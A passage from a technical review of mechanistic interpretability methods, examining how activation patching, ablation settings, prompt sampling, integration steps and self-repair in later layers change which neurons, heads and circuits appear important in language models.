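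They also fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that later circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions, which supports the claim that the original circuit was out of date. The method isn't practical, though, because it requires doing the full training first.

Finally, Chen and colleagues compared gradient, intervention and circuit methods on arithmetic. The circuit moved least when they located it with attribution patching on connections (1.27), followed by two gradient methods, DEPN (1.29) and WAGLE (1.31). It moved further with a learned mask (1.55). They take this as a sign that gradients have some "foresight" about which parts will matter after training, which is plausible because fine-tuning changes weights by following gradients. But a small movement doesn't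 prove that the selection was right, because freezing the whole model would reduce the movement to zero.

We can learn even less about knowledge neurons from the comparison. Chen and colleagues class Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron method as an intervention method and DEPN as a gradient method, although both use IG with a baseline of zero. They also pair DEPN with fine-tuning and knowledge neurons with direct editing. Accuracy on the science questions was 26% with DEPN and 23% with knowledge neurons, but the different ways of updating the model could account for the entire gap.

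## Do the rankings survive a change of settings?

A single attribution method can produce different rankings depending on which replacement value, output measure, prompts and rule for picking the top neurons the user chooses. Small changes to these choices can move important parts of a model in or out of the selection. Most of the evidence comes from attention heads, whole MLP blocks or the connections between them, so it is only indirect evidence about neurons.

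### Noise or a matched prompt?

Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt with random noise. The main alternative is to use a matched prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two, mostly in GPT-2 models.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested two ways of corrupting the input, adding noise and swapping in a matched prompt, on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks were restored at a time, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with matched prompts. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. This matters because Meng and colleagues used such a peak, found with noise, to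 argue that middle MLP layers recall facts. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the effects were more concentrated with matched prompts.

Restoring several blocks together also raised the peak. With noise, restoring five blocks at once had 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring each one separately. The blocks may depend on each other, like the neurons in the AND network.

Zhang and Nanda tested attention heads on the task of naming who receives a gift, for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second mention of the giver and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the measure, noise and matched prompts each found six of the circuit's 13 main heads, but not the same six. Noise missed all three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, while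 matched prompts missed both heads that detect the repeated name. When they instead changed the recipient and the first mention of the giver, nearly every combination of settings found all three name movers.

### Probability or logit difference?

A probability can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In the gift task with matched prompts, the right name had an average probability of 3% in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. A head had to lower it by about 2.7 points to count as detected. One of the two heads known to work against the right name lowered it by 2.2 points, so it was not detected. Both heads were detected using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

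If a model gives "Dublin" a probability of 98%, removing a neuron that opposes "Dublin" can raise the probability by at most 2 percentage points. Knowledge-neuron scores use probabilities, so they may understate the effect of such neurons when the model is confident.

The measure also affects which tokens seem important. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the factual prompts with noise, the MLP blocks at the subject's last token had 1.74 times as much effect as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as much by logit difference. Yu and Ananiadou provide some direct evidence on neurons. Their score selected neurons from earlier layers of Llama-7B when they replaced probability with log probability.

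### Zero, an average or another prompt?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested circuits published by other researchers, using different settings. Each test ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour remained. The original study of the gift circuit had replaced the other heads' outputs with averages at particular token positions and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. The table shows how changes to the test affected this kind of score.

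| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly for connections |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

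The last change can greatly alter the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second calculation, and some scored tens of thousands of percent.

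The replacement value can also supply a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a Pythia-2.8B circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because that prompt pointed to the other sport.

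Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing the connection destroyed that information, so the connection seemed necessary. Replacing its value with the one from another prompt of the same length changed nothing, because the positions were the same. Other researchers had judged three circuit-finding methods on this model against the connections needed under zero ablation, and all three had scored badly. All three got a perfect score once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the right answer.

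However, a change of replacement value doesn't always matter, and it left the top 50 neurons for verb agreement in pythia-1b unchanged.

### A different sample of prompts

Researchers usually average scores over a set of prompts, and a different set might give a different ranking. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores for connections between heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. When they computed the exact effect of patching each connection, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the average.

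Effects vary across prompts, so a score from a single prompt is unreliable, but averaging helps a lot. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the average effect, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of that effect. The ranking will still be uncertain among connections with similar scores, and the cut-off will separate some of them.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts 100 times with replacement to see how often the selection changed. They found a circuit from each sample using attribution patching with integrated gradients (IG). They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average intersection over union (IoU) between pairs of circuits. In the "later year" task, the model must complete a date with a year after the one in the prompt.

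| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gift | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gift | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gift | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

They suggest an IoU of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of these five reached it. The verb agreement circuit in GPT-2 small scored 1.00, but it seems to have been a single connection.

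The first column may exaggerate the problem. Resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. But for the gift task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts after resampling and on only 15% with new datasets, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the choice of prompts.

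The results for paraphrases are more encouraging, but they compare whole datasets, so they don't show that a ranking from one prompt holds when the prompt is reworded. For single neurons, Niu and colleagues found that knowledge-neuron scores were much more consistent across prompts for some kinds of fact than for others.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. The most common one, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits, but only 94 connections appeared in at least 30%. Similarly, the neuron rankings in pythia-1b agreed much better on the top 50 neurons than on the top 1,024.

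A low IoU can also result mostly from a difference in circuit size. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IG circuit had 28 connections when average activations were the replacement and 16 when the replacement came from the counterpart prompt. Their IoU was 0.57, which means the larger circuit contained all 16. When the researchers also took the median score over prompts instead of the sum, the circuit had ten connections, and only three were among the 28. In this case, how scores were combined across prompts affected the circuit more than the replacement value did.

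### How many integration steps?

Méloux and colleagues also compared IG's full path with the single gradient used in attribution patching and with an average of the gradients at the path's two ends. The numbers of shared connections below are calculated from their circuit sizes and IoU values.

| Model and task | Circuit from the path | Circuit from one gradient | Circuit from two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
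| GPT-2 small, gift | 20 | 12 (9 shared) | 19 (16 shared) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gift | 7 | 7 (4 shared) | 448 (7 shared) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 26 | 16 (11 shared) | 16 (11 shared) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 25 | 18 (15 shared) | 16 (15 shared) |

In GPT-2 small, adding a second gradient recovered most of the circuit found using the path, but in the two agreement tests it recovered no more than a single gradient did. The GPT-2 result is more meaningful because the GPT-2 circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 90% of prompts, while the Llama circuits in the table gave a different answer on most prompts.

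Extra steps didn't help IG for neurons in Chang and colleagues' planting test. If computing time is limited, it is probably better used on more prompts than on hundreds of steps.

### The top neurons in each layer or in the whole model?

In the same planting test, a quota for each layer usually found more of the planted neurons than a single list for the whole model. But Chang and colleagues had planted the neurons at random across all the layers, which is the arrangement that suits a quota best, so the result doesn't show that a quota is generally better. If a behaviour depends on neurons in a few layers, a quota forces the method to include useless neurons from the others. With whole-layer IG, however, a single list can rank a neuron higher just because zeroing its whole layer does more damage, since the scores in each layer add up to the effect of zeroing that layer.

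### When later layers compensate

Later layers can compensate for an ablated component and so hide its importance, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the top answer with the total effect of the ablation.

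For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also deprive later layers of information they need. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

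In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

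Self-repair of this size could reverse a ranking of neurons. Suppose one neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of "Dublin", but later layers restore 0.3 when it is ablated. Another neuron adds 0.3, and nothing compensates for its loss. Ablating the first neuron lowers the logit by 0.2 and ablating the second lowers it by 0.3, so ablation ranks the second higher. A score for direct effects ranks the first higher. Both scores are accurate, but ablation measures how much the output changes without the neuron, while the direct effect measures what the neuron contributes in normal operation.

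Multiplying every score by the same factor can't correct for self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that its amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and ablating a helpful head made the right token more likely.

Some neurons in the last MLP block partly cancel what an attention head has written. If the head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. One study measured this repair for a head in Llama-7B, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so there was no fixed set of repair neurons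 to switch off.

These experiments ablated heads or whole layers, which change the residual stream much more than a single neuron does. But later layers can compensate for ablating a neuron too, since two of the neurons that attribution patching missed in Pythia-12B had direct effects far larger than their total effects.

### States that the model never reaches

Ablation can put the model into a state that never occurs on real text, and so change the output in ways that have little to do with the ablated part's normal role. This is one form of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

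Some self-repair is a side effect of this kind. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream shorter, which reduces the divisor and magnifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other part of the model responds, the logit of the right token changes by

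$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Measuring a logit difference doesn't solve the problem, since the smaller divisor magnifies differences as well.

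Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's activations with ones from other text, 99% when they used averages and 100% when they used zeros. They estimate that this shrinking makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but treat that figure as rough.

Unnatural states can also make a component look less effective than it is. On normal gift prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small put 58% of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the giver, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When they used a matched prompt instead of noise, the heads still attended mostly to one name.

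The researchers then restored the earlier heads that control where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole logit difference in the run with the matched prompt, but only 49% of it in the noisy run. The noise had probably also disrupted other parts that the name movers rely on, so someone who used only noise would credit these earlier heads with only about half of the effect. Noise also gave a negative score to a head that normally helps the model. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason for their advice to use matched prompts where possible.

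### What researchers can do about it

Matched prompts keep each activation within its normal range, but many behaviours have no obvious counterpart prompt. Li and Janson propose a more general method, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. On the gift task, for the median component, the constant did a third as much damage as the average. The resulting ranking of heads and MLP blocks had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, higher than the rankings from zeros, averages or random text had.

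Optimal ablation is harder to apply to neurons because it needs a separate search for each one. It also doesn't prevent self-repair. The search selects the constant that does the least damage, which could result in choosing one that makes later layers compensate more.

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation and holding the normalisation divisor at its original value. Fixing the divisor removes one source of self-repair, but later heads and neurons still respond to the ablation. A researcher could hold their responses fixed too, but would then measure only direct effects and miss the query neurons, which work by activating later neurons. Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which changes only what particular later components receive from the ablated one. This can show where the compensation happens, but testing every pair of neurons would take far too many runs, so it is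 practical only for a short list of neurons selected by another method.
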